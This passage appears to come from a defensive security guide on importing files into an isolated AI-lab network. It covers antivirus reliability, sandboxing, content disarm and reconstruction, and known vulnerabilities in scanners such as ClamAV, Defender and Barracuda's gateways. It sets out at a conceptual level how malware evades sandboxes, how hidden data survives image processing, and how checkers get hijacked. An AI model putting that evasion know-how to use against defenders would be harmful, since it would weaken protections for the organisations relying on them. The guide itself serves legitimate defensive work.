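The verdict on a single file can also change between scans. In the year of daily rescans, 42% of the programs switched between "malicious" and "harmless" at least once when a single alarm counted as detection, compared with 3% when the researchers required two. More than half of the individual changes reversed by the next day. These figures come from 65 engines, so a kiosk with a few stable ones should see fewer reversals, but staff should not release a quarantined file just because a second scan finds nothing.

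Some malware gets past every engine at first. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files, 805 of them PDFs, that all of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines initially missed. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated engines detected each one. Because the team deliberately sought such files, the count doesn't show how often engines miss malware. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) reports a rate for malware captured in two organizations. Antivirus engines had not detected 47.7% of it at the time of capture, but by July 2018 only 4.4% remained undetected. The later figure somewhat understates what the engines missed, because the researchers relied partly on antivirus verdicts to decide which files were malicious.

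Files that nobody needs urgently, such as a dataset for next quarter's training run, can wait outside the network for a month and then be scanned again with fresh signatures. The kiosk can also keep copies of everything it has admitted and rescan them every week, so staff learn of an infection even if they can't prevent it. Waiting doesn't help against malware made for a single target, because the vendors may never receive a sample.

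### How the test files affect the score

Published detection rates also depend heavily on the files used to measure them. Research on malicious PDFs illustrates this, although it tests experimental classifiers rather than commercial antivirus products.

*RIT-PDFMal-2026* (Alani and Damiani, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 24,337 PDFs, 11,102 of them malicious. Alani and Damiani trained five classifiers on three quarters of the files and tested them on the rest. The best classified 99.49% of the test files correctly. It flagged 0.18% of the harmless PDFs as malicious, about six files, and missed 0.9% of the malicious ones, about 25.

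The test files came from the same collection as the training files, which makes the task easier. The malicious PDFs are from VirusTotal, while a web crawler found the harmless ones, so any systematic difference between the two sources can help the classifier. Its decisions depended most on how often "/JavaScript" appeared, then on whether the PDF contained text and how large the file was. A small, scanned invoice without a text layer resembles the malicious group in two of those three respects. Alani and Damiani took steady results across ten different splits as proof that the classifier generalizes, but all ten splits used the same collection.

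Classifiers can lose accuracy on files that differ from their training data. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) trained several classifiers on Contagio, an older and widely used collection, and then tested them on about 45,000 later PDFs. The new harmless files were more varied and included bills, books and forms. One classifier's accuracy fell from 99.15% to 85.15%. It still caught 97% of the malicious files, but the share of harmless files it flagged rose from 2% to 25%. At that rate, a kiosk would quarantine one in four harmless documents. The most accurate classifier fell from 99.99% to 97.31%.

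Contagio is an easy test. According to Alani and Damiani, earlier researchers found that 44% of its entries were duplicates and that 74% of its malicious files used only JavaScript and actions that start when the file opens. Liu and Nicholas found in *PdfRep* that both Contagio and a newer collection, CIC, differed markedly from the malicious PDFs on VirusTotal. The 45,000 later PDFs included malware from CIC, so the harder test may not have been representative either.

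Before relying on any engine, operators should run it on a few thousand harmless files from their own suppliers. This measures how often the engine will raise false alarms on the files they receive, but not how well it detects malware.

### How many engines, and which ones

Three to five engines from different developers are enough for most import routes. *Malicious Behavior Detection using Windows Audit Logs* (2015) shows how quickly the gains from adding engines shrink. When an alarm from any engine counted as a detection, McAfee and Symantec together detected 96% of the malware, and adding Kaspersky raised this to 98%. Kaspersky thus cut the misses from 4% to 2%, whereas an engine that missed 10% of files independently of the other two would have cut them to 0.4%. The paper calls these detection rates optimistic, partly because much of the malware was more than two years old.

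The March 2026 scores leave the same uncertainty, because totals for each product don't show how much their misses overlap. Offline, F-Secure missed about 140 of the 10,000 samples, Bitdefender 240 and ESET 360. If those misses were independent, scanning with all three would miss about 0.1 samples. If they overlapped completely, it would miss about 140.

To choose engines that work well together, a buyer needs each engine's results for each file. Suppose engine A misses 60 of 1,000 recent samples. Engine B misses 70, including 50 that A also missed. Engine C misses 120, but only 15 of those are files that A missed. A and C together therefore miss 15 files, while A and B miss 50, even though B misses fewer files than C on its own. The practical method is to start with the engine that has the best offline score, add the one that catches the most samples still missed, and stop when another engine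 adds only a handful of detections. A specialist should run this test on a separate machine, because it involves handling live malware.

A buyer who can't run such a test can still avoid obvious duplicates by asking each vendor whose engine and signatures the product contains. Choosing vendors with customers in different regions also helps, because those vendors are likely to receive different malware. US organizations have to leave out Kaspersky because the Commerce Department banned its sales and updates in 2024.

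For an AI cluster, the sample should include Linux malware, because the machines inside will mostly run Linux and AV-Comparatives tested only Windows. Linux programs make up about 1% of the main EMBER2024 collection but 6% of the files that every engine missed at first. This is only a hint that engines are weaker on Linux, because the collection wasn't designed for this comparison.

Every extra engine needs its own license, memory and daily updates. It is also one more complicated parser that a malicious file could attack.

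### Running files in a sandbox

All the scanning methods except emulation examine a file without running it. A sandbox runs the program, or opens the document, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running as software on a real one) and records what happens over several minutes. If a PDF viewer starts a command window or a software library begins reading password files, the sandbox reports it, even if no engine has a signature for the file. The operator then deletes the virtual machine.

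The sandbox should run the same software versions as the isolated environment, because an exploit may work on only one version. It also needs simulated network services, since some malware does nothing until it can contact its controller.

Alani and Damiani argue that behavior is a poor basis for detection because malware is already active by the time its behavior reveals it. This is a strong objection on a desktop computer, but a kiosk runs the file in a disposable virtual machine, which should contain the damage unless the malware can break out. The time each file takes is a more serious drawback at a kiosk.

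The enterprise study gives some idea of what a sandbox adds. Its behavioral analysis rated 2,940 files as malicious. VirusTotal had no record of 127 of them, and three or fewer engines had flagged another 128. The researchers counted the 127 unknown files as malware but labeled the other 128 only "suspicious", so some of those could be false alarms.

Malware often avoids detection by checking where it is running. A sandbox may have few processors, no personal documents and no mouse movement, and malware that detects these signs can behave harmlessly. Other malware waits for a certain date or runs only on a computer with a certain name. Malware aimed at an AI cluster could stay inactive until it detects the specialized processors used for training, which an ordinary sandbox doesn't have.

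Malware can also behave differently on different machines or at different times outside sandboxes. *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, a 2023 USENIX Enigma talk, presented data from 5.6 million computers on samples that did this. Operators are more likely to catch such malware if they run each program on two or three differently configured machines, move the clock forward by several weeks, and add ordinary documents and simulated mouse movements. These steps don't help if the malware waits for a trigger that the operators haven't thought to imitate.

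At five minutes per file, one virtual machine can test 288 files a day, and twenty can test 5,760. That is enough for software packages and for documents with active content, but not for the millions of text files and images in a training set. The kiosk should run the antivirus scans before the sandbox, so that it doesn't spend five minutes on malware that an engine can recognize in a fraction of a second.

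## Rebuilding documents and images

A file can pass five antivirus engines and still contain an exploit that none of their vendors has seen. Nobody can tell which files contain one, so the import route uses content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) to rebuild every document and image that reaches this stage.

### From the original to a new file

The CDR tool first identifies the file's type, because each format needs its own parser. Some products use the parser as the type check. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from Everfox, which sells equipment for moving data between networks, describes an appliance that lets through only what one of its configured parsers can read.

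The parser breaks the file into parts, such as pages, paragraphs, pictures and links. The tool keeps only the parts that are on a list of permitted elements. It then writes a new file, recalculating every length, position and header instead of copying them, so a false picture width in the original header isn't carried over.

Documents often contain other files, such as a spreadsheet inside a report. The tool puts each of these through the same steps and applies the same depth and size limits as for archives. If it can't process an embedded file, it should leave that file out, as Everfox's appliance does.

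The last step is to discard the original, though Everfox describes doing this earlier, as soon as the tool has extracted a description of a PDF's contents and before it builds the new file. An operator may want to keep a copy in quarantine storage, but that copy must never enter the isolated environment.

### A PDF, object by object

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects that refer to one another. A viewer starts at an object called the catalog and follows the references from there. Here is a simplified one-page invoice:

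```
 1  Catalog        pages: 2    when opened: 7    attachments: 8
 2  Page list      first page: 3
 3  Page           size: A4    content: 4    font: 5    picture: 6
 4  Content        compressed drawing instructions
 5  Font           character widths    font program: 9
 6  Picture        company logo, as a JPEG
 7  Action         run this JavaScript: ...
 8  Attachment     "prices.docx": 10
 9  Font program   shapes of the letters
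10  Attached file  a Word document
11  (unused)       4 kilobytes that no other object refers to
```

A viewer that supports JavaScript would run the script in object 7 as soon as someone opened the invoice. The CDR tool also starts at the catalog, but its list of permitted elements includes only one catalog entry, the page list. It therefore never reaches the script or object 11, and it doesn't have to determine whether the script is malicious.

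The tool follows the page list to the page and its content. It decompresses object 4 and finds instructions such as "use this font at 11 points, move here, show these characters". It reads the instructions one at a time and writes the ones it recognizes into a new object. It also decodes the logo into pixels and encodes them as a new JPEG.

The font is harder. Many fonts contain small programs that adjust the shapes of letters, and attackers have often exploited flaws in the software that reads fonts. A tool that copies object 9 unchanged would copy an exploit along with it. It can rebuild the font, which requires another complicated parser, or substitute a font of its own, which may garble unusual symbols such as those in mathematical papers. The result with a substitute font looks like this:

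```
 1  Catalog        pages: 2
 2  Page list      first page: 3
 3  Page           size: A4    content: 4    font: 5    picture: 6
 4  Content        new drawing instructions
 5  Font           one of the tool's own fonts
 6  Picture        company logo, encoded again
```

The attached Word document goes back to the type check as a separate file. If it passes every check, the kiosk can deliver it alongside the invoice, which is simpler than putting it back inside the invoice.

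### What happens to a Word file

A .docx file is a ZIP archive containing the text as XML, the pictures as ordinary image files, and lists of links between the parts. The tool reads the XML and keeps permitted elements such as paragraphs, tables and headings. It rebuilds the pictures, writes new XML and packs everything into a new archive. Macros are stored in a separate part, so the tool leaves them out by not creating that part.

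Other dangers are in parts of the file that are harder to remove. A link can make Word fetch a template from an outside server, and the template may contain a macro even if the document doesn't. An old feature called Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) lets a field in the middle of the text start another program. Embedded objects, such as equations from older versions of Word, can also carry exploits. A tool that removes only macros would miss all of these.

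### Stripping, rebuilding and converting

Vendors use the name CDR for treatments of different strengths. The weakest is content sanitization, which strips active content from the file. Rebuilding the file in the same format is stronger, and converting it to a simpler format is stronger still. Votiro's *A Complete Guide to Content Disarm and Reconstruction (CDR)* describes three numbered types, which are not in order of strength. Type 1 produces a flattened PDF, Type 2 strips active content, and Type 3 is supposed to remove malicious code while keeping the file fully usable. A buyer should therefore ask what a product does with each format.

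Fortinet's *Content disarm and reconstruction*, part of the manual for a network firewall, describes stripping, in which the firewall removes macros, JavaScript, hyperlinks and embedded media from Office documents and PDFs without changing the text. Fortinet's *file content-disarm-reconstruct* lists separate switches for DDE, linked objects, embedded objects, PDF forms and several kinds of PDF action. Each switch covers a danger the developers already knew about. An exploit in the invoice's font program or logo would stay in the file, because neither is active content.

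Stripping can also miss content it is meant to remove. The PDF format lets a writer replace any letter in a name with its numeric code, so "/J#61vaScript" means the same as "/JavaScript". A tool that searches only for the usual spelling will leave the script in place. The tool that rebuilt the invoice avoids this problem because it copies only the names on its own list.

New Zealand's GCSB ranks conversion above sanitization because conversion separates the data from the format that presents them. An exploit usually depends on a detail of the original format, such as a malformed font or a false length, that the new format may not be able to represent. Sanitization tries to leave the original content "as intact as possible", so such details can remain. GCSB's examples of sanitization are removing document properties from Office files, removing or renaming JavaScript in PDFs, and removing camera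 data from JPEGs. One of its examples of conversion is turning a PowerPoint presentation into a series of JPEG images.

Converting a file to another complex format achieves less. According to its manual, OPSWAT's software can turn an old Word .doc into a new .doc, a .docx, a PDF or a Rich Text Format file. All four can hold embedded objects, so the benefit depends on what the software writes into them. GCSB sees no benefit in converting some types, such as XML, although any file encoded inside the XML still needs converting.

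Anyone writing or assessing a list of permitted elements can use the inspection and sanitization guidance that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has published for individual formats, including PDF, Microsoft Office and JPEG. The guidance explains how someone could use each structure in a format to attack a reader or hide data, and recommends an action such as validating, removing or replacing the structure.

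### The NCSC's pattern for importing data

Rebuilding and converting both require parsing the original file, and an exploit in that file could take over the tool during parsing. The attacker would then control what the "clean" file contains.

In July 2018, Britain's NCSC published a pattern for safely importing data that vendors summarize as "transform and verify". A machine outside the isolated environment transforms each complicated file into a simple format. A second component treats the result as untrusted and checks that it follows the simple format's rules. The data enters only if it passes this check, and software inside can then turn it back into a PDF or Word file for the reader.

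A protocol break comes between the two. The outside machine ends the incoming network connection, extracts the data and sends it on by a much simpler method. The inside machine then starts a new connection. An attack on the network software therefore stops at the outside machine. Copying files from a visitor's USB stick to a clean drive does a similar job at a kiosk, because the stick and its file system go no further.

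Glasswall's *Secure UK government networks & systems*, another vendor's brochure, divides the verification into syntactic and semantic checks. For an invoice converted to a simple record, the syntactic check might require the date to be written like 2026-11-30 and the total to be a number. The semantic check would reject 31 February, or a total that differs from the sum of the items. A false invoice with a real date and correct arithmetic would pass both checks.

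Some vendors, including Glasswall and Everfox, put the verifier in hardware using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be configured for a single task. In Everfox's appliance, one server extracts the content into a simple data structure, an FPGA verifies the structure, and a second server builds the new file. An FPGA configured this way runs no ordinary software that a malformed file could hijack. Its logic can still contain mistakes, so the rules it checks need to be simple enough to review thoroughly.

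NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, warns against using a data diode to bring in untrusted content and then making it safe with software parsers on the trusted side. Those parsers would have to process the attacker's original bytes. For a cross-domain system, the NCSC's term for a controlled connection between networks of different trust, the guide says hardware should verify at least the structure of untrusted content. It also warns about values encoded inside other values. A valid string of letters and digits may decode to something dangerous, so the verifier should decode it and check the result.

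Digital Watch reports that the NCSC is deprecating its original import and export patterns, including the 2018 one, and will gradually replace them. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from May, says that six new design principles have replaced the NCSC's older ones for new systems and that the agency has promised template patterns. Anyone designing a system now should look for those templates first. The 2018 division of labor remains useful because it doesn't depend on any particular product.

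### Dangerzone and a verifier of nine lines

Dangerzone is an open-source program for journalists, who often have to open documents from strangers. It turns each page into a picture and then makes a new PDF from the pictures. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with* quotes Dangerzone's original developer, Micah Lee, who compares this to printing a document and scanning it back in.

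Dangerzone first opens Word files and similar documents with LibreOffice, a free office suite. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024) explains that the design assumes a determined attacker will find a flaw in such software and take it over. Dangerzone therefore runs this stage in a container, a closed-off part of a Linux system, without network access or administrator rights.

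An ordinary container sends requests directly to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so an attacker could use a kernel flaw to escape. Since version 0.7.0, Dangerzone has placed gVisor, a substitute kernel from Google, between the two. The software that opens the document sends its requests to gVisor, which handles most of them itself and is allowed to make only a few kinds of request to the Linux kernel. An attacker must now break gVisor before attacking the Linux kernel. All of this runs inside a virtual machine on Windows and macOS but not on Linux, so operators who run an import route on Linux should add a disposable virtual machine, as the security-focused operating system Qubes does for its own PDF converter.

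The container sends out nothing but pixels. Dangerzone's output begins with a four-byte number giving the count of pages. Each page then consists of a four-byte width, a four-byte height, and three bytes for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A verifier for this format could be as short as this:

```
read page_count
if page_count is 0 or above 1,000: REJECT
repeat page_count times:
    read width and height
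    if either is 0 or above 10,000: REJECT
    size = width × height × 3
    copy exactly size bytes
    if the data end early: REJECT
if any bytes are left over: REJECT
```

The pixels need no checking, because every possible byte is a valid shade of red, green or blue. Pages follow one another and are not nested, so the verifier can process each page and discard it before reading the next. The limits on width and height save memory and prevent integer overflow. Without them, an attacker could declare a page of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. In 32-bit arithmetic that product wraps around to zero, so a careless program would reserve no memory for the page. With the limits, the largest possible page is 300 million bytes, which fits in a 32-bit integer.

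One programmer can review these nine lines in an afternoon and test every branch. The PDF standric runs to about a thousand pages, and a viewer also has to read the fonts, image formats and scripts that a PDF can contain. For data more complicated than pixels, Sergey Bratus of DARPA recommends generating the intake code automatically from a formal model of the format. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, he advises this even for formats that look simple, because programmers easily forget to check how one field relates to another.

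Such a simple format takes up a lot of space. At 150 dots per inch, an A4 page measures 1,240 by 1,754 pixels and takes up about 6.5 megabytes, so a ten-page report becomes 65 megabytes before Dangerzone compresses it again. The new PDF also starts out as pictures without text. The Eclectic Light Company's *How to open a suspicious document or app* (2026) describes how Dangerzone uses text recognition to make it searchable. Recognition makes mistakes, especially with tables and equations.

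The sandbox covers only the stages up to the creation of the pictures, so text recognition runs outside it. An attacker who has taken over the converter can choose the pixels that the recognition software reads, and that software is far more complicated than the verifier. An import route should run text recognition in its own sandbox or leave it out.

An attacker who compromises the converter can also change what the pages show, such as the bank account number on an invoice, and the verifier would pass the altered document. Calling the supplier to confirm an important figure would catch this, but nobody will do that for every document.

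### What the research systems achieved

Few independent measurements of CDR exist, and vendors describe their own products favorably. Several academic systems have published results, the most detailed of which are for JPEG images.

In *Open Image Content Disarm And Reconstruction*, Belkind, Dubin and Dvir (2023) collected 1,805 malicious JPEGs from VirusTotal. Their system first rejects any image that its software library can't read or that has more than 30 million pixels. This removed 213 files, some of which may have been scripts with a few JPEG bytes at the front. The pixel limit would also reject harmless photographs from many current phones, so operators would have to raise it.

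The system processed the other 1,592 files, or 88.2%. It extracts the pixels, shrinks the picture to 97% of its size and enlarges it again, blurs and sharpens it slightly, and converts it from JPEG to PNG and back. Belkind and colleagues sent the processed files to VirusTotal, which detected no malware in any of them.

They also tested each step separately. Converting the image to PNG and back removed all the malware, but resizing and filtering removed none. The malware was in the metadata or after the end of the image data, and resizing and filtering apparently kept this data when they saved the image. A simple image cleaner could have the same flaw if it uses a library that copies metadata by default. ImSan, Oak Ridge's image sanitizer, avoids this flaw.

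The perfect score is limited evidence that CDR handles exploits safely. By the category counts that Belkind and colleagues cite, only about 6% of the malicious images were exploits, while 62% contained hidden web-page frames or PHP, a language for web servers. Rebuilding an image easily removes hidden scripts. Exploits are more dangerous to the CDR system itself because they could take it over while it processes the file, and a VirusTotal scan of the output would not reveal this.

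Resizing and filtering are meant to destroy steganography, which hides data in an image's pixels. Belkind and colleagues used three tools to hide messages in about 3,280 harmless pictures, and the complete system made every message unreadable. Shrinking a picture to 99% of its size and restoring it destroyed 89.5% of the messages from one tool, and shrinking it to 97% destroyed all of them. The researchers then wrote a fourth tool that repeats each part of a message across a block of eight by eight pixels. Resizing failed against it every time, but the filters still worked. Because the system's code is public, an attacker with access to it could keep experimenting until a message survived all the steps.

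Image quality fell slightly. The rebuilt pictures scored 0.963 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how much the pixel values changed, averaged 32.9 decibels, or a typical error of about 5.8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Conversion alone also reduces quality, because saving a JPEG again loses some detail. Belkind and colleagues write that it leaves the quality unchanged, but they report 37.6 decibels for this step, which implies an error of about 3.4.

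For a training set of ordinary photographs, conversion alone is probably the better choice because it removed all the malware in the test and changes the pixels less. As with model weights, hidden data can't run until another program extracts them, and a model trained on blurred images could learn from the blur. For medical scans or other images whose exact values matter, the tool should save the pixels in a lossless format such as PNG.

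PDFs gave a similar yield. Dubin (2023), in *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of PDF Files*, tested PdfCDR on well-known collections. It rebuilt 90% of the malicious files and quarantined the other 10%, which were encrypted or had an abnormal structure. Quarantine is a good outcome for malicious files, but many ordinary PDFs also break the standard, as Robinson's testers found, so operators should find out how many harmless files a CDR system refuses before relying on it.

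PdfCDR also turns published detection rules into rules for disarming, so it can respond to a newly reported attack without a software upgrade. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of Microsoft Office OLE files* (2024) uses the same method for OLE, the older format behind .doc and .xls files. It explains that the method is necessary when the flaw is in the program that reads the file and a permitted, well-formed element can trigger it, because a faithful rebuild would keep that element. The rules help only after someone has found and described the attack, so CDR depends on detection for this kind of exploit. Conversion to pixels avoids this weakness because the output no longer contains the element.

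The OLE system disarmed and rebuilt "most of the threats" in its tests. *Content Disarm and Reconstruction of RTF Files a Zero File Trust Methodology* (2023) presents DeepCDR, a system for Rich Text Format (RTF), a simpler word-processing format that attackers often use. Belkind and colleagues report that DeepCDR prevented all the attacks. Dubin, who developed it, also co-wrote the JPEG paper, so a test by another group would be stronger evidence.

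### What users and investigators lose

All three treatments remove macros, including harmless ones that a finance department needs every month. Recreating a macro inside the isolated environment is usually safer than making an exception for the file.

Rebuilding keeps formulas if the list of permitted elements includes them. A modern Excel file stores each formula and its last result, but converting the file to comma-separated values keeps only the result. If a supplier changed a price without recalculating the sheet, the total will be wrong, and people inside the isolated network won't have the formula they need to see why.

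Rebuilding a file also destroys the supplier's digital signature, so readers inside the network have to trust the kiosk's record of who signed the original. If the signature may matter in court, staff should store the original outside the network.

Metadata can contain exploits and private information, but some of it is necessary. Many phones save photographs sideways and record the correct orientation in the metadata. If a tool deletes this record without first rotating the picture, the training set will contain sideways images. The metadata may also include licenses, dates and sources, so the tool can copy the required fields into a separate table and validate them as plain text.

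CDR also destroys evidence. Belkind and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, because when a system disarms an attack without recognizing it, nobody learns that the attack took place. Everfox's software by design doesn't look for malicious content and logs only failures to extract or build a file. This is another reason to scan the originals before rebuilding them. A laboratory that expects targeted attacks should also keep encrypted copies of the originals outside the isolated network for several months, so that investigators can re-examine them when a new exploit becomes public.

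When a rebuilt report has lost a chart, the quickest remedy is to ask for the saved original, which administrators can retrieve after a false positive, according to Fortinet's manual. If the network is isolated, staff should instead view the original on a disposable machine outside it, or ask the supplier for the chart in a simpler format.

Users also need to be told when transformation has affected a file's content, which is one of the NCSC principles that Everfox lists. A notice such as "removed: one macro, two linked files" is more helpful than a general warning on every document. For datasets, the kiosk can compare the number of pages, words or images before and after transformation, and hold the batch if the figures differ more than expected.

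### Choosing a treatment for each file

The best way to rebuild a file depends on how people will use it as well as on its type. The same PDF might become images for a reader and plain text for a training set.

| File and purpose | Treatment | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or Word report, to read | Convert to pixels, then build a new PDF | Links, exact text |
| PDF, for a text dataset | Convert to plain text | Layout, pictures, many tables |
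| Word document, to edit | Rebuild as .docx | Macros, embedded objects |
| Slides, to view | Convert to images | Animations, speaker's notes |
| Spreadsheet, for its data | Convert to comma-separated values | Formulas, formatting |
| Spreadsheet, for its formulas | Rebuild, permitting only listed functions | Macros, links to other files |
| Photographs, for training | Rebuild from the pixels | Metadata, a little detail |
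| Medical scans | Rebuild from the pixels in a lossless format | Metadata, unless copied separately |

The table leaves out stripping because a route meant to stop capable attackers should use it only when no stronger method preserves what the user needs. One example might be an engineering drawing in a rare format that no available tool can rebuild. Staff could then strip what they can, open the drawing on a separate machine and keep it off the main network.

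Operators should test their choices on a few hundred past deliveries and ask the people who use the files to look for damage. They should also check what the tool does with a file it can't rebuild. Some products may offer to strip the file instead, or to pass on the original with a warning. An attacker could then avoid the rebuild just by damaging a file slightly, so operators should always quarantine files that fail to rebuild.

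## Protecting the machines that do the checking

The programs that scan, unpack and rebuild files can have exploitable bugs, like any other software. Because the kiosk opens every file automatically, an attacker can exploit these bugs without tricking a person into opening the file.

### Why attackers go after checkers

An antivirus engine parses far more formats than a document viewer does. Besides PDFs and Office files, it reads installers, disk images, and programs packed with tools that malware authors used twenty years ago. Any of its parsers may contain a bug, and the sender controls which one runs by choosing which file to send.

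Scanners also tend to run with high privilege, because on an ordinary computer they have to read every user's files and delete malware from system folders. In *Attacking EDRs Part 4*, p0w1_ (2025) calls Microsoft Defender an interesting target because it comes with Windows, runs under the powerful SYSTEM account, and unpacks many formats.

CDR tools support fewer formats than scanners but often parse them more thoroughly. A scanner can search a PDF for scripts and skip the fonts, but a CDR tool has to decode everything it rebuilds.

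On a basic kiosk, the malware-scanning engines and the file converter run on the same computer that writes the clean drive and signs the list of files. An attacker who fully takes over that computer through an engine or the converter could pass a malicious file as clean, alter harmless files, and add an exploit aimed at machines inside the isolated network, all under a genuine signature.

### The Barracuda email gateways

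Attackers used a checker in this way against customers of the American company Barracuda, whose Email Security Gateway is an appliance that screens incoming mail. One module looked inside attached TAR archives but didn't properly check the names of the files in them, so a specially written name made the appliance run the attacker's command. The exploit worked without anyone opening the email, even when the archive had a harmless extension such as .jpg.

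The attacks began by October 2022. Barracuda noticed unusual traffic from its appliances in May 2023 and sent out a patch two days later, but the intruders had already installed programs that let them keep their access. In June Barracuda told affected customers to replace their appliances, regardless of which patches were installed. It found signs of compromise on about 5% of the appliances in use. The security company Mandiant, which investigated, attributed the attacks to a group that it believes spies for China.

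The same group returned in December 2023 with malicious Excel attachments, this time exploiting a flaw in an open-source spreadsheet parser that the appliance's virus scanner used.

### Old bugs in ClamAV

ClamAV's developers publish details of its flaws, so its record is easier to study than that of closed engines. This can make ClamAV look worse than competitors that may have just as many flaws.

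The most serious flaw that ClamAV (2025) fixed in June was in its PDF parser. It could crash the engine or possibly let an attacker run code, but only if the operator had raised the limits to at least 1,024 megabytes per file and 1,025 megabytes per scan, far above the defaults. An operator who raised the limits to catch malware padded with zeros may have exposed the kiosk to this flaw.

The same release fixed a bug in ClamAV's copy of a decompression library. The library's own developers had fixed it in version 18.03, released in 2018. Many checkers include copies of other people's parsers, and updating the operating system doesn't update those copies.

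Three ClamAV releases between July and November 2026 fixed 24 flaws in the scanner's own code and one in a bundled library (ClamAV, 2026). At least 15 of the 24 were memory errors, such as writing beyond the memory the program had reserved. Most of the others let a file use up processor time, memory or disk space.

One of these flaws had been in the unpacker for FSG, a tool that compresses Windows programs, since 2004. The security company Trail of Bits, working with Anthropic, found it and two others fixed in July. Another flaw, in the unpacker for a similar tool called PESpin, dated from 2005. Tianchu Chen of the Chinese company Tencent found it using Atuin, an automated discovery engine.

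Cisco, whose Talos group develops ClamAV, credits three teams with reporting the same flaw, dating from 2007, before that July release. They were Trail of Bits, Calif.io working with Anthropic's model Claude, and Chen with Atuin. Three teams found this 19-year-old bug at about the same time, so attackers with similar tools can probably find it too.

Cisco saw no evidence that the July flaws allow an attacker to run code, and it expects memory protections on modern 64-bit systems to prevent this in most cases. It also says attackers have used similar flaws to run code on Windows. The documented effect of most ClamAV flaws is a crash, which still helps an attacker if the kiosk treats a file with no scan result as clean.

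The August fixes covered two flaws in the ZIP parser, both introduced in version 1.5.0. When Cisco published its advisory on August 7, exploit code for both flaws was already public, but Cisco had not yet released fixed versions of its own security products. Cisco knew of no malicious use. *Multiples vulnérabilités dans ClamAV* (2026), a security notice from the French government's CERT-FR, lists crashes, leaks of confidential data and bypassing of security policy among the risks from the November flaws.

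Automated searches have also found flaws in the libraries that converters use. In August 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep, its AI bug finder, had found 20 flaws in open-source software including FFmpeg, which decodes audio and video, and ImageMagick, which converts images.

Unpackers can also fail without a memory error. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 2026) describes archive tools that compare file names byte by byte, so they treat "ß" and "ss" as different. Apple's file system can treat them as the same, so a file whose name uses one spelling can overwrite a protected file whose name uses the other. A kiosk can avoid such collisions by saving unpacked files under numbers and keeping their original names in a separate list.

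### Flaws in Microsoft's scanning engine

Defender's Malware Protection Engine had several flaws in 2026 that a malicious file could trigger. One, CVE-2026-45584, became public in May. Cybersecurity Help's *Heap-based buffer overflow in Microsoft Malware Protection Engine* (2026) explains that scanning a specially made file could let an attacker run code and take over the system. Cybersecurity Help knew of no public exploit.

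Microsoft fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-55012, in July. The attacker needs no account on the machine, but a user has to do something, such as open a downloaded file. At a kiosk, plugging in a USB stick and starting the scan might be enough. Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw and rated exploitation "less likely". Action1's *CVE-2026-55011* describes a similar flaw in the same engine.

An attacker can exploit other flaws only if they can already run a program on the computer. The best known, RoguePlanet, gives the attacker full control. A researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published exploit code for it in June 2026. A notice from ADGM, a financial center in Abu Dhabi, reported no confirmed attacks.

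Microsoft patched RoguePlanet in July, but the researcher soon found that the patch could make Defender quarantine enormous files until the disk was full, according to TechSpot. That attack needed a specially configured file server and Microsoft's cloud reporting service. In September the researcher released another exploit, ShieldCrash. *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it gave full control of Windows machines that had that month's patches. *Microsoft Defender Falls Into a Patch-and-Bypass Cycle* (Ofonagoro, 2026) traces the chain from RoguePlanet through a third exploit, ShieldBreak, to ShieldCrash.

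An untrusted PDF can't use these local flaws by itself. But if it exploits a CDR tool running with few privileges on a Windows kiosk, the attacker can run a program there and could use a flaw like RoguePlanet to take over the whole machine. Converters should therefore run on a separate physical or virtual machine from a highly privileged scanner.

Finding a crash is easier than finding a way to run code. p0w1_ tested Defender by feeding it huge numbers of altered files and found nine bugs. Some could stop Defender as soon as it scanned the file, but none seemed to allow code execution. Microsoft judged that the bugs didn't need immediate fixes, but fixed them without announcement shortly after p0w1_ published the results.

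### When another engine adds more risk than detection

Every additional engine is another program that an attacker can target. Let *q* be the chance that the attacker has a working exploit for a given engine when the file arrives. If these chances are independent, the chance of a working exploit for at least one of *n* engines has the same form as the false-alarm rate:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

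Suppose *q* is 5%. The detection figures below come from the earlier example in which each engine misses 10% of malicious files and half of those are new to every engine.

| Engines | Malware missed per 10,000 malicious files | Chance that at least one engine is exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 526 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 501 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 500 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 500 | 64.2% |

Adding a second engine catches 474 more malicious files and raises the chance of a takeover by almost five percentage points. Adding a fourth and a fifth raises that chance by more than eight points in total but catches only one or two more files.

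The two columns measure different kinds of harm. A malicious file that the scanners miss still has to survive the rebuild and reach a program inside the isolated network that it can exploit, but a hijacked engine on a basic kiosk can tamper with every file that passes through. So when all the engines share one operating system, two are probably enough.

Running each engine in its own virtual machine lowers this risk. Suppose the attacker has a 1% chance of also having a way to break out of the virtual machine. With five engines, the chance that the attacker can both exploit an engine and escape is 22.6% × 1%, or about 0.23%. That is less than a twentieth of the risk from one engine without isolation, so using three to five engines is reasonable if the operator isolates them.

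The formula is only a rough guide because products that share an engine or an unpacking library also share its flaws. This makes the true chance lower than the formula gives, but it also lets one exploit work against several products. The value of *q* is also unknown and depends on the attacker. It may be close to zero for an ordinary criminal, but it could be 50% for an intelligence service with months to prepare. At 50%, five engines give a 97% chance that at least one is exploitable. An AI laboratory that expects attacks from intelligence services should plan for a takeover of at least one checker.

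### Faster patches and fewer formats

Patching is the cheapest defense. It stops attackers who use published flaws, but an attacker with a zero-day exploit can still get a malicious file through the check, alter other files and try to reach the isolated network.

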